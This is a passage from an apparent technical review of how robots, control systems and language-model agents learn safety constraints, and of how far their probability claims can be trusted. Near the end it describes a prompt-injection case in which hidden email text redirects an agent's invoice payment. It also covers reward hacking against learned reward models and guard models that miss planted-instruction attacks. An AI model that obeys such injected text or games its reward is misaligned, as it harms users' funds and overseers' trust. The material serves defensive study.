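In a simulated navigation task of 1,000 steps, the unfiltered agent spent an average of 287 steps in states that the learned value function rated unsafe. A filter with a fixed threshold reduced this to 140 steps, and the adaptive filter reduced it to between 20 and 54, depending on the target error rate. The unfiltered agent reached 5.9 goals per run, while the filtered agents reached about one. Huriot and colleagues use the learned safety value both to count violations and to state their guarantee. If the value function misses an obstacle entirely, its successive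 estimates can agree with each other even as the car hits the obstacle.

Other recent work uses conformal prediction at different points in the system. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) uses it to decide when to switch to a learned backup, after measuring how safe that backup is in practice. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) trains a network to give small prediction sets while keeping the measured coverage above a target. Because training has optimised the measured coverage, only fresh data can confirm it. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists conformal coverage among the assumptions of its safety guarantee. That assumption is one of the hardest to justify because the method is meant for environments that change over time.

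### What testing alone can show

Developers can also ignore the posterior, run the finished agent many times and count the violations. Suppose it completes n independent trials without one. If its true violation rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

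The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. If 300 trials produce no violations, they support a violation rate of at most 1 per cent. Supporting a rate of at most one in a million takes about three million trials without a violation. If each trial is a ten-minute drive, that is 57 years of continuous driving for one car. A single violation in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and any change to the policy means starting the count again.

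By this standard, many safety results for learned constraints are modest. The eleven safe plans from Chou and colleagues' Gaussian-process planner support a violation rate of at most 24 per cent. Lindner and colleagues' 100 random seeds without a violation support a rate of at most 3 per cent, if each seed counts as an independent trial. Feldman and colleagues flew their improved controller on a real quadcopter 30 times. Even if every flight was safe, that would support a rate of at most about 10 per cent. The flights were also not fully independent, because they covered six routes flown five times each.

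The bound also applies only to the mixture of conditions in the trials. Suppose route B closes on one day in a hundred, and the agent then always breaks the constraint by taking route C. Its violation rate is 1 per cent, and it has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 trips on separate days without a violation. A developer who wants to know how the agent behaves when B is closed should close B in the test. Thirty clean trials with B closed are better evidence that the agent avoids C in that situation than 300 clean ordinary trips.

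Simulation makes it practical to run millions of trials, but the resulting bound applies to a real car only to the extent that the simulated traffic and the simulated constraint match the real ones.

### How much checking researchers have done

The table compares what researchers measured in ten studies and where their data came from.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Setting |
|---|---|---|
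| Scobee and Sastry | Accuracy of a single estimate | Simulated grid; 16 volunteers walking |
| Papadimitriou and colleagues | Accuracy of the constraint, safety of the policy | Mainly simulated grids |
| Chou, Ozay and Berenson | Expected and observed violations, with constraints drawn from the belief | Simulation; some demonstrations from virtual reality |
| Chou, Wang and Berenson | Safety of 11 plans at a stated level of 90 per cent | Simulation |
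| Liu, Luo and colleagues | Violation rate and reward | Simulated robots; recorded motorway traffic |
| Xu and Liu | Violation rate and reward | Simulated robots; recorded motorway traffic |
| Subramanian and colleagues | Violation rate, reward, and calibration for single trajectories | Simulated robots; motorway driving |
| Qiu and colleagues | Share of misclassified points | Simulation; robot arm, without an error rate |
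| Feldman and colleagues | Coverage and miss rate over repeated tests | Simulation; 30 quadcopter flights |
| Kim and colleagues | Share of spills let through at a stated target | Robot arm |

The last two studies test a stated error rate most directly, and both use methods that learn from labelled examples of unsafe behaviour. Among methods that infer a constraint from safe demonstrations, the test with eleven plans comes closest to a coverage test. A low violation rate doesn't show whether claims made with 90 per cent confidence are correct 90 per cent of the time.

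Real-world evidence is also scarce. Liu, Xu and colleagues write in their survey that most test beds are simulated and that few studies have examined how learned constraints generalise to real control. The motorway test bed uses recorded traffic, but the researchers set its limits themselves, so it does not show whether a method can recover the gap that German drivers actually keep. The survey discusses medicine only as a potential application, and none of the ten studies used clinical data.

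When there is no ground truth to check against, human judgement can take its place, though it is less objective. For the quadcopter flights, one of the researchers watched 100 simulated flights and marked 52 as unsafe, for reasons such as passing too close above a table. The stated miss rate therefore depends on what that person considered unsafe. Feldman and colleagues suggest checking whether the region learned from one person's labels covers the errors that another person marks, and keeping separate regions if it doesn't.

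In Scobee and Sastry's walking experiment, the demonstrators were human and the researchers knew the constraint exactly, because they had put the obstacle on the floor. Moving the obstacle 50 times and recording new walks each time would be tedious, but it would test a method's coverage on real people.

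## When is the posterior confident and wrong?

Bayes' rule divides probability among the candidate constraints in the model. If none of them describes the true constraint, the probabilities still add up to one, and more data concentrate them on whichever candidate best predicts the demonstrations. The posterior can then become very narrow around a wrong answer. This is an example of misspecification, which means a false assumption in the model about the possible constraints, the reward, the expert or how the vehicle moves.

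In the three-route example, suppose a learner sees the driver take route B three times and assumes that route A is worth 10 to the driver. It computes a probability of 0.998 that A is off limits, whatever A is really worth. If the driver values A at 6, the correct probability is 0.593. Even when A is allowed, this driver takes B three times in a row about two-thirds of the time. After ten trips by B, the learner computes a probability below one in a billion that A is allowed.

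A learner whose model leaves out a relevant condition can also make the more dangerous mistake of treating an unsafe road as allowed. Suppose A is worth 10 but is off limits in wet weather because it crosses a ford, and the learner's model doesn't include weather. The learner sees three trips by B, all on wet days, and then one trip by A on a dry day. Under the hard-constraint formula, the trip by A rules out every candidate that forbids A, so the probability that A is off limits drops to exactly zero, as do the variance and the entropy. Nothing in the posterior would prompt the developers to ask about A, and the agent will drive into the ford the next time it rains.

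From the same four trips, a model with three equally probable candidates for A (always allowed, off limits in the wet, always off limits) instead gives a probability of 0.998 that A is off limits in the wet. BICRL's finite penalty would delay the error in the simpler model but not prevent it. With a penalty of 5 and route C closed, ten wet trips by B and ten dry trips by A reduce the probability that A is off limits to 0.0002. Omissions like the simpler model's are likely in tasks such as the motorway merge that Liu, Xu and colleagues describe.

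### Failure that has become inevitable

An inference can avoid both of these mistakes and still return a different constraint from the one the expert had in mind. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, and Yang and Sibai relied on that proof for their learned barriers. If a driver must cross a forest without hitting a tree, the failure set contains the states in which the car has already hit a tree. The backward reachable tube also contains the states from which the car will hit a tree whatever the driver does.

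The proof starts from the fact that a driver who never hits the tree never enters the tube either, since entering it leads to the tree. The best policy under a ban on the tree is therefore also the best policy under a ban on the whole tube, and demonstrations cannot show which ban the driver had in mind. (The tube is defined by the worst possible disturbance, such as a gust of wind at the wrong moment. In milder conditions, a lucky driver could enter it and get out again, which the proof overlooks.)

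Next, the learner compares the expert with an agent that has no constraint and gives each state s the score

log( ρ_agent(s) / ρ_expert(s) ),

where ρ measures how often each of them visits s. Both earn a bonus for varied behaviour, so each visits every state that its constraint leaves open. The expert never visits the tube, which makes the score infinite there and finite everywhere else. The infinite scores therefore mark the tube and not just the tree.

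Real experts don't visit every safe state. Qadri and colleagues note that demonstrations from many tasks cover more of the space, but a safe state that no task leads to would still get an infinite score, as route C would while B is open.

Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car with one circular obstacle, using about 200 demonstrations from trained artificial experts. One version of the car could change its speed and direction about twice as fast as the other. The learned constraints resembled the tubes that a standard numerical solver computed. The less agile car had the larger tube, and the agile car's tube was almost the same as the obstacle. According to Qadri and colleagues, researchers in this field commonly use agile systems, which gives the impression that the methods recover the failure set itself. The experiment used only three training runs, one obstacle and one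 type of vehicle, so it supports the result less strongly than the theory does.

The tube depends on the vehicle, so a constraint learned from lorries that need 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second would keep a car 50 metres back at that speed, even though the car needs only 25. If the car had to start closer than 50 metres at that speed, no policy would satisfy the constraint.

In the other direction, the outcome depends on how the agent uses the constraint. A planner that looks ahead using the lorry's own braking ability will slow down in time. A filter that only checks whether the current state lies in the car's tube would allow a lorry to travel at 20 metres per second when it is 26 metres from the tree, and the lorry would hit the tree at about 14 metres per second.

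Qadri and colleagues also expect a constraint to be too cautious when it moves from a moderately agile vehicle to a less agile one. That doesn't seem to follow in the case they describe, where the first vehicle's tube lies inside the second's. A lorry that can still avoid the tree can stay out of every state from which it couldn't, including all those in the car's tube. Banning the car's tube therefore adds no restriction for a lorry that plans ahead.

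To recover the failure set itself, Qadri and colleagues suggest learning one constraint from each of several vehicles and keeping only the states that all of them forbid, but they have not tested this. It would remove the part that depends on each vehicle, but it would also accumulate dangerous errors, because a failure state drops out if any one constraint misses it. If each of five constraints had an independent 5 per cent chance of missing a given state, the combination would miss it 23 per cent of the time. They also suggest learning the constraint from features that don't depend on the vehicle's dynamics, such as the distance to the nearest tree, though someone has to choose those features in advance.

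A posterior computed from demonstrations with a car can be narrow and correct about the car, but its spread contains no information about lorries.

### Moving a constraint to a new task

A new task can cause problems even if the vehicle stays the same. Their severity depends partly on whether the learner keeps the constraint separate from the reward or combines the two. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) combines them and reports that this simpler method performed well. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this method inverse reward correction and compares it theoretically with ICRL.

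The upper bound on the number of samples needed to learn the correction is smaller than the bound for ICRL by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. ICRL needs more samples because it has to estimate which actions would have earned more reward than the expert's, while the correction only has to make the expert's behaviour optimal.

The saving makes the agent less safe elsewhere, for the same reason that a penalty transferred badly in the earlier two-path example. A correction of −3 for route A explains the trips along route B, but when B closes, A is the best route left and the agent takes it.

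Yue, Wang and colleagues prove that transferred cost functions preserve safety in the critical regions shared by the old and new environments, whereas a change in the rewards or dynamics can cancel out a reward correction. They also give a sufficient condition, based on how similar the two environments are, for the transferred costs to lead to a nearly optimal policy. These results favour explicit constraints. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise argues that learned rewards transfer efficiently to new tasks only if safety is modelled explicitly. Lindner and colleagues add that a single penalty shared between tasks can be impossible to learn even when the rewards are known.

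The safety result applies only where the two environments overlap, so it does not cover a road that exists only in the new town. A cost function that wrongly permits A in the wet will also wrongly permit it in the new town.

### Errors in a learned model of the dynamics

Methods based on the KKT conditions, which relate a locally optimal path to the constraints that limit it, used to require known dynamics. In *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) train a neural network on the demonstrations to predict the next state, then infer the constraint as if those predictions were correct. They also analyse how much the network's errors change the inferred constraint.

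Let ψ be the network's weights, and let z(ψ) be the solution of the inference problem, which consists of the constraint's parameters and the multipliers. The equation F(z, ψ) = 0 collects the conditions that a solution must satisfy. For weights close to the fitted ones, ψ̂,

‖z(ψ) − z(ψ̂)‖ ≤ ‖(∂F/∂z)⁻¹ ∂F/∂ψ‖ · ‖ψ − ψ̂‖ + terms of order ‖ψ − ψ̂‖².

The first factor on the right measures how strongly an error in the dynamics carries over to the constraint. Suppose a driver at 20 metres per second starts to brake 45 metres behind a parked van. If the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops after 25 metres, so the driver meant to leave a gap of 20 metres. A learned model with a braking rate of 7.6 metres per second squared predicts a stop after 26.3 metres, which gives a gap of 18.7 metres.

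At 40 metres per second, the factor is four times as large, and the same 5 per cent error in the brakes shortens the inferred gap by 5.3 metres. A posterior that treats the dynamics as known includes none of this uncertainty.

The analysis holds only for small errors, and the theorem doesn't specify how small. The matrix ∂F/∂z must be invertible, and it isn't if the demonstrations leave the constraint undetermined. The bound also measures error in the network's weights, although two networks with very different weights can make the same predictions. Finally, it compares two solutions that share every other assumption, so it doesn't bound the distance from the true constraint if the reward is wrong or the expert is careless.

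Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four simulated systems, with one demonstration each and a constraint described by a single number. The method recovered the squared radius of the quadcopter's obstacle exactly. For a swimming robot, it estimated the squared radius as 0.0484 instead of 0.04, which makes the obstacle's radius 10 per cent too large. For the half-cheetah, it estimated the limit as −2.98 instead of −3.

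The fourth system, a four-legged ant, also had its limit at −3, but the method estimated it at −2.05 and so ruled out almost a full unit of the permitted range. Zhang and colleagues link this to demonstrations that were farther from satisfying the KKT conditions, and so farther from optimal. ICSDICE, an earlier method that also uses recordings of mixed quality, estimated the limit at −3.99, which allowed almost a full unit of the forbidden range.

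### Experts and rewards that break the assumptions

Experts can be suboptimal for many reasons, and the model may account for only some of them. The noisily rational model allows for slips, but not for the habit of a driver who has taken B for twenty years and never considered A. One remedy is to add habit to the model. With a 10 per cent prior chance that the driver takes B out of habit regardless of the constraints, three trips by B give a probability of 0.906 that A is off limits, instead of 0.998. Further trips by B never raise it above 0.91, because habit explains them as well as a constraint does.

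Zhang and colleagues' main method, counterfactual KKT, depends heavily on a good expert. It alters the expert's actions at random, predicts the results with the learned dynamics, and keeps the altered paths that are predicted to earn more reward than the expert's. It then trains a network to treat those paths as forbidden, because a perfect expert would have taken any better path that was allowed. The supporting proof assumes that the expert's trajectory is the best possible and that the dynamics and long-run values are exact.

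In five simulated robot tasks, at least 92 per cent of the selected paths broke the true constraint. The experts in these tasks came from a benchmark and followed the rewards closely. If a driver had instead overlooked a good route, the method would wrongly infer that the route was forbidden.

Errors in the reward are more damaging. Zhang and colleagues replaced the known reward with a neural network trained to predict it, and counted how many of the 1,000 steps in an episode broke the constraint. For the last column, they also trained the network to match the true reward's gradient, which is how the reward changes with small changes in state and action.

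| Simulated task | Known reward | Learned reward | Learned reward with matched gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with a speed limit | 2.8 | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| Ant with a joint limit | 15.3 | 89.4 | 67.0 |
| Hopper | 17.6 | 65.1 | 37.3 |
| Half-cheetah | 54.3 | 133.5 | 51.1 |
| Walker | 74.3 | 138.0 | 100.2 |

Learning the reward increased the average number of violations on every task, although the results varied widely between the ten training runs. The KKT conditions use the gradient of the reward, and a network can predict the reward's values well while getting its gradient wrong. Matching the gradient helped on all five tasks, but it requires the true reward, which developers don't have when they need to learn one.

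### Gaussian-process bounds with unknown constants

The Gaussian-process planner of Chou, Wang and Berenson assumed that the true constraint was a random draw from the process. Safe Bayesian optimisation makes a different assumption. This technique tunes a system by trial, for example a robot's controller or a medical treatment, and tries only inputs x that it considers safe, meaning that an unknown function f(x) is at least some threshold h. The function is fixed, and safety depends on a bound

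|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ w σ(x)

that holds for all inputs at all times with high probability. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian process fitted to the trials so far, and the width w is a constant B plus a term for measurement noise.

B must be at least the norm of f in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the space of functions that the kernel generates. The norm grows with the function's height and how abruptly it changes. For a common smooth kernel with a length scale of 1 metre, any function that falls from 1 to −1 over 2 metres has a norm of at least 1.5. If the fall takes half a metre, the minimum is 4.1, and if it takes 10 centimetres, the minimum is 20. Choosing B therefore means assuming, before any measurement, how steep the edge can be.

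*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), which applied the technique to robots, assumes a bounded norm in its safety theorem. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), Fiedler, Menn and colleagues report that, to their knowledge, every implementation replaced the full formula for w with a rule of thumb, such as setting w to 2. They also found no way to derive B from what someone could realistically know about a practical problem. To measure the consequences, they generated 100 functions with a norm of 10 and ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on each function.

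| Version | Unsafe runs, average (%) | Unsafe runs, worst function (%) | Runs that never got started (%) | Final performance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w fixed at 2 | 3.95 | 28.62 | 1.93 | 88.75 |
| B = 2.5, too small | 0.86 | 13.38 | 3.16 | 88.76 |
| B = 10, correct | 0 | 0 | 30.40 | 82.45 |
| B = 20, too large | 0 | 0 | 68.34 | 76.69 |
| Slope limit only | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 90.90 |

With B at 2.5, the algorithm was supposed to be safe with 99 per cent probability. It was, on average over the 100 functions, but on the worst function more than one run in eight was unsafe. A developer has only one real function and can't tell whether it is like the worst one. Setting B very high doesn't solve the problem, since at twice the correct value two thirds of the runs never started.

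The last row is the remedy that Fiedler and colleagues propose. It uses the Gaussian process only to choose promising inputs, and decides which inputs are safe from a limit L on the slope of f and a limit E on the noise. After a measurement y at x, another input x′ counts as safe if

y − E − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h.

If y is 5, E is 1, L is 2 per metre and h is 0, every input within 2 metres is safe. This guarantee is certain if L and E are correct, and engineers understand a slope better than a norm. But if the true slope is 4 per metre, an input 1.5 metres away could be unsafe. In the experiments, the researchers calculated L from the true function and added 10 per cent, which nobody could do with a real system. They also point out that estimating L from trials is circular, because the trials already have to be safe.

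Later work hasn't removed the difficulty. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure safety in practice when it depends on a norm bound. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates the norm from data and proves a safety theorem for the result. It also notes that slope limits are about as hard to estimate as norms. Methods that use a slope limit or an estimated norm don't transfer directly to constraints learned from demonstrations, because they need measured values of f, which a safe demonstration doesn't provide.

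### How optimisation finds the errors

A small share of errors in a constraint can cause a large share of violations, because the agent looks for high reward and forbidden states often offer it. Suppose a town has 100 forbidden shortcuts, each worth 10, while the best permitted route is worth 8. If the learned constraint independently misses each shortcut with a probability of 1 per cent, there is a 63 per cent chance that it misses at least one. An agent that maximises reward will then take a missed shortcut and commit a violation.

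An exact posterior from a correct model doesn't have this problem. Its probabilities take into account all the data that the agent uses to choose, so routes chosen at a stated safety of 0.95 are safe 95 per cent of the time, however greedy the choice. This guarantee doesn't necessarily hold when the model is wrong. If the model is overconfident about the safety of some profitable routes, the agent will favour those routes.

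Zhang and colleagues' maze experiments show the effect. They used three methods to learn maps of the forbidden regions in four simulated mazes, then used each map to plan routes from 20 starting points. SMODICE, one of the three, is an imitation method that they adapted to produce a map. Each table cell gives the return, which is negative because the reward penalizes distance from the goal, followed by the percentage of time steps that broke the true constraint.

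| Maze | True map | SMODICE | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | −58.2 / 1.8 | −47.1 / 17.5 | −45.8 / 17.4 | −55.6 / 4.2 |
| Wide | −70.2 / 3.2 | −58.2 / 22.6 | −63.4 / 20.0 | −68.5 / 8.5 |
| Disk | −48.5 / 0 | −46.4 / 18.1 | −47.1 / 14.0 | −48.3 / 8.0 |
| Zigzag | −68.3 / 6.0 | −45.6 / 23.0 | −56.4 / 20.9 | −62.4 / 9.3 |

In all twelve comparisons, the planner with a learned map earned a higher return than the planner with the true map and broke the constraint more often. (The planner with the true map had a few violations because the controller cut across corners when following its routes.) Some of the differences in return are small, especially for counterfactual KKT, but the pattern is what one would expect if planners were routing through places that a map wrongly showed as open.

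An agent that earns much more than the experts did on the same task deserves suspicion. It may have found a better permitted route, or a forbidden one that the learned constraint fails to rule out. ICRL training corrects the constraint errors that the agent exploits in the simulator, but a road closure or a new reward after deployment can lead it to others.

### What can catch a wrong model

A richer family of constraints is the most direct remedy, and it worked for the ford, but somebody had to think of including the weather. If the developers add ten yes-or-no conditions to be safe, such as darkness, roadworks and school hours, there are 1,024 combinations in which a route might be allowed or forbidden. If the prior treats these combinations as independent, evidence about one gives no information about the others, so almost all of them keep a 50 per cent probability of being forbidden.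 To learn from a realistic number of trips, the model needs further assumptions about which conditions matter, and those can be wrong too.

Tests of model fit can show that something is missing without showing what. In the ford example, the only candidates left after the dry trip allow A and predict that a driver will take B on about 12 per cent of trips. The driver took B on three trips out of four. Under these candidates, the probability of at least three such trips is 0.6 per cent, which should prompt the developers to look at those days more closely.

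The KKT conditions also fitted the ant's demonstrations unusually badly, which would have been a reason to distrust the limit of −2.05. The robot arm of Chou, Ozay and Berenson enlarged its model when no single box could explain a contact. That test is less sensitive because it detects a problem only when every candidate is impossible. It would have missed the ford, where the trips were improbable but not impossible.

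No test of fit would reveal the wrong value for route A. A learner that assumes A is worth 10 concludes that A is off limits, which predicts the trips by B almost perfectly. The better explanation, that the driver doesn't much like A, predicts the same trips, so the data give no reason to prefer it.

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs compare the current situation with the training data and can stop the agent when the two differ. In the ford example, a detector would help if every demonstration had been in dry weather and the detector had rain as an input. But three of the four trips were in wet weather, so rain is familiar, and a detector that receives the same inputs as the constraint model may not register rain at all. Likewise, a lorry on the road where the cars were recorded looks familiar unless the detector also receives the vehicle's braking power.

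Asking someone about A would settle the matter, but a program that selects questions by posterior spread would put A near the bottom of its list. Developers can reserve some questions for randomly chosen cases in which the posterior is confident. Ten such questions have an 89 per cent chance of exposing at least one error if 20 per cent of the confident verdicts are wrong, but only about a 10 per cent chance if 1 per cent are wrong. In the second case, an agent that seeks high rewards may find an error before the developers do.

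## Do these methods work for agents built on language models?

An agent built on a language model reads and writes text and calls tools, such as an email client or a payment system. Researchers have learned constraints for such agents from human judgements, but none of their methods computes a posterior over possible constraints. Some of the methods come with a stated probability, which can refer to anything from a single response to an average over thousands of prompts.

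*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to pay an invoice. The agent reads the amount from an email, but hidden text in the email redirects the payment to a new account. In a control task, the state is a list of positions and speeds, and a wall is in the same place whoever is driving. For the invoice agent, the state is the user's request plus everything the agent has read, and whether a payment is allowed depends on whether the user or a stranger asked for it.

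The harm is also concentrated in a few actions. An agent can pay 9,999 invoices correctly and empty the account on the next one, so a low average error rate is a poor measure of the damage.

The learned constraint can be a cost model that scores responses for harm during the language model's training, a separate classifier that screens requests, responses or actions while the agent runs, or a boundary in the numbers that the language model computes internally. All three learn from examples that people or automatic tests have marked as harmful, which the safe demonstrations in earlier sections did not include. These examples remove some of the guesswork about what is forbidden, at least for texts that resemble them.

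### A cost model and a safety test

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a network learns a reward from people's comparisons of responses, and the language model then trains to maximise that reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a cost model, which learns from judgements about which of two responses to the same prompt is more harmful. The cost model uses the Bradley–Terry formula with cost in place of reward. The language model must keep its average cost over all prompts at or below a threshold τ.

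During training, the researchers apply the threshold to a pessimistic estimate, the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation. They then test the finished model on prompts they have held back and calculate an upper bound on its average cost,

U = C̄ + t s / √m,

where C̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the cost on m prompts, and t comes from Student's t distribution at confidence 1 − δ. With 4,000 prompts, a mean of −1, a standard deviation of 10 and δ at 0.1, U is about −0.8. The model passes if U is no higher than τ. Otherwise the method returns "no solution found", and the developers can go back to the model they had. (The printed algorithm compares U with zero, which is the same test only when τ is zero.) Under the assumptions of the t-test, the method returns a model with too high an average cost with probability at most δ.

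With the safety threshold τ at 0 and the allowed failure rate δ at 0.1, none of 30 trials returned an unsafe model. If the trials were independent, that would support a failure rate of at most 9.5 per cent, just under the 10 per cent limit. But they were not fully independent, because the researchers drew the training sets by resampling. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the trials did not show that the test can reject an unsafe model. In single runs at five thresholds, the method met all five, while Safe RLHF, an earlier method without the test, missed the two strictest.

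The probability refers to the model's average cost over prompts, and the t-test behind it assumes that the sample mean is roughly normal. Rare harm can break that assumption. Suppose 9,999 responses in 10,000 have a cost of −5 and the last has a cost of 100,000. The true average is about +5, so the model is unsafe. Yet a sample of 4,000 prompts, far too few when harm is this rare, has a 67 per cent chance of containing no such response, in which case U is −5 and the model passes. Chittepu and colleagues offer Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative, which requires only a limit on the possible costs. With costs between −5 and 100,000, it would add about 1,700 to the sample mean, so hardly any model would pass.

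The meaning of a zero cost is also unclear. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the costs of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every cost would fit the human judgements equally well but could turn a pass into a fail. Safe RLHF has extra training terms that push the costs of harmful and harmless responses apart, but Chittepu and colleagues leave these out, so nothing in their training objective sets zero at the point where people would separate harmless responses from harmful ones.

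The cost model also determines which models count as unsafe in the 30 trials, so those trials can't reveal its mistakes. As a separate check, the researchers had GPT-4 compare responses to 100 new prompts for harmlessness. GPT-4 picked the new method's response 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times, with 25 ties. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in 15. The guarantee assumes that prompts in deployment come in the same mixture as in training, and the researchers leave changes in that mixture to future work.

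### Ensembles of reward models

Training a language model to maximise a learned score tends to exploit the score's errors, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues (2023) tried to limit this by training several reward models. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), one of their rules for combining the models' scores uses the lowest score, and another accounts for the variance between scores. If three models score one response 6, 6 and 6 and another 9, 9 and 3, the second response has the higher average, but the lowest-score rule ranks the first higher.

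An ensemble of reward models helps only where its members disagree. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles did better than single reward models, and better still when the members differed from the start of pretraining rather than only in fine-tuning. Some reward hacking remained even then because all the members made similar errors.

Later work has mostly reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose members share most of one network, and others that average the weights of several reward models into a single model. The averaged model gives only one score, so there is no disagreement to measure. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (August 2026) still treated when averaging evaluators helps as an open question that needed a theory, and repeated that diverse ensembles do not prevent all failures.

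### A boundary in the model's representations

A language model turns a text into long lists of numbers, 4,096 per layer in two of the models that Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, studied. They borrow the idea of a flat-sided safe region from Lindner and colleagues and place it among these numbers. A text counts as safe if

φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ for every face k,

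where f is a list of features computed from the model's internal numbers, φₖ is the direction of a face and ξₖ is its threshold. If the text falls outside, the method shifts the internal numbers towards a nearby point inside and lets the model carry on writing.

Lindner and colleagues could guarantee safety because their region contained only mixtures of policies known to be safe. The region of Chen and colleagues has the same shape but lacks this guarantee. They fit its faces as a classifier to texts labeled safe or unsafe, so unsafe texts can still lie inside.

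For each language model, the researchers fitted the boundary on attacks (prompts designed to get a harmful answer) of the three most effective types. They then tested it on nine types, most of which were not used in the fitting. The last two columns compare how well the boundary and an ordinary neural network classify texts.

| Language model | Attacks that succeed, no defence (%) | Attacks that succeed, with boundary (%) | Boundary's accuracy (%) | Ordinary network's accuracy (%) |
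|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.92 | 0.26 | 91.24 | 97.28 |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77 | 3.25 | 90.82 | 92.90 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57 | 11.81 | 83.96 | 87.56 |

The ordinary network classified texts more accurately on all three models, but the boundary worked better for steering. Steering hardly changed scores on a standard multiple-choice exam. These are good results against unfamiliar attacks, but Chen and colleagues report that steering can make Ministral's answers incoherent under attack, and an incoherent answer presumably counts as a failed attack. Also, when they used the same boundary to reject requests outright, Ministral's exam score fell from 63.4 to 28.5 per cent. If a rejected question counts as a wrong answer, the boundary put roughly half of the harmless exam questions on the unsafe side.

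The method gives no probability. It measures how far a text is from a face of the boundary, but not how confident anyone should be that the boundary is in the right place. The researchers trained each boundary from five random seeds, so they could have counted how many of the five resulting boundaries a text satisfies, but they used the seeds only to measure variation in the results. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) builds on this work and examines whether flat faces are the best shape. Its learned boundary converged to two planes, which the paper treats as suggestive evidence that a simple linear description is enough for this kind of classification.

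### What a guard model's confidence is worth

A guard model is a separate language model that labels a prompt or a response as safe or unsafe. Its confidence is a probability calculated from the scores it gives the two labels, so it applies only to a single prompt or response.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 data sets in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4 percentage points for prompts and 11.4 for responses. Several guards gave most of their verdicts, including many wrong ones, with more than 90 per cent confidence. On prompts disguised to get past safety training, the guard WildGuard had an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 92.8 per cent but a calibration error of 34.9 points. A guard can therefore classify unfamiliar prompts well and still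 give probabilities that are too inaccurate to use.

The error also depended on which language model had written the response. For the guard Llama-Guard, it was 10.5 points on responses from Llama2 and 49.4 on responses from Solar. A developer who replaces the agent's language model would therefore have to check the guard again. Liu, Huang and colleagues found that rescaling a guard's confidence after training reduced the error.

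A newer guard gets its probability from Bayes' rule. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) hide parts of a text and measure how well their model fills the gaps, first assuming the text is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. If the text is 19 times as probable under the second assumption, the guard gives a probability of 0.95 that it is unsafe. The researchers report a calibration error of 8.75 points, compared with 13.84 for Qwen3Guard.

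That 0.95 assumes that half of all texts are unsafe. If only one text in a thousand is unsafe, the same evidence gives a probability of about 0.019. The prior matters more here than on a grid because benchmarks usually contain far more harmful texts than ordinary use does.

*CorrectGuard* (2026) describes a different remedy, a second model that estimates whether the guard's decision is right. On 13 data sets not used to train the second models, the best combination still had an average calibration error of 20.6 points.

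Most guards were trained to moderate text, and *ToolSafe* (2026) says they struggle with the risks of an agent's tool calls. The results in *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) support this. Llama-Guard-3-8B, which the paper describes as a production classifier, caught 85 per cent of a curated set of violations. It caught only 54 per cent of the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in what an agent reads, and blocked 10 per cent of harmless cases. If a guard had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly blocking each step, only 12 per cent of harmless 20-step tasks would finish without interruption.

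Unsafe actions are also hard to detect when agents operate a computer through its screen. In *OSGuard* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 48 per cent of unsafe actions with a suitable prompt, but 21 per cent inside a guard designed for another benchmark.

### Deciding when to stop and ask

An agent doesn't have to choose between acting and giving up, because it can hand the decision to a person. Conformal methods use past cases with known outcomes to set the level of suspicion at which it should do so. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, apply this to a whole run, from the first search to the final answer. Each step j gets a risk score Sⱼ between 0 and 1, and the run's score is

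S = 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂) … (1 − Sₙ).

Ten steps with a score of 0.05 each give a run score of 0.40. The method accepts runs that score below a threshold, which is set so that the expected share of all runs that are both accepted and fail stays below a target. This limit holds however the steps depend on one another, as long as future runs are exchangeable with past ones.

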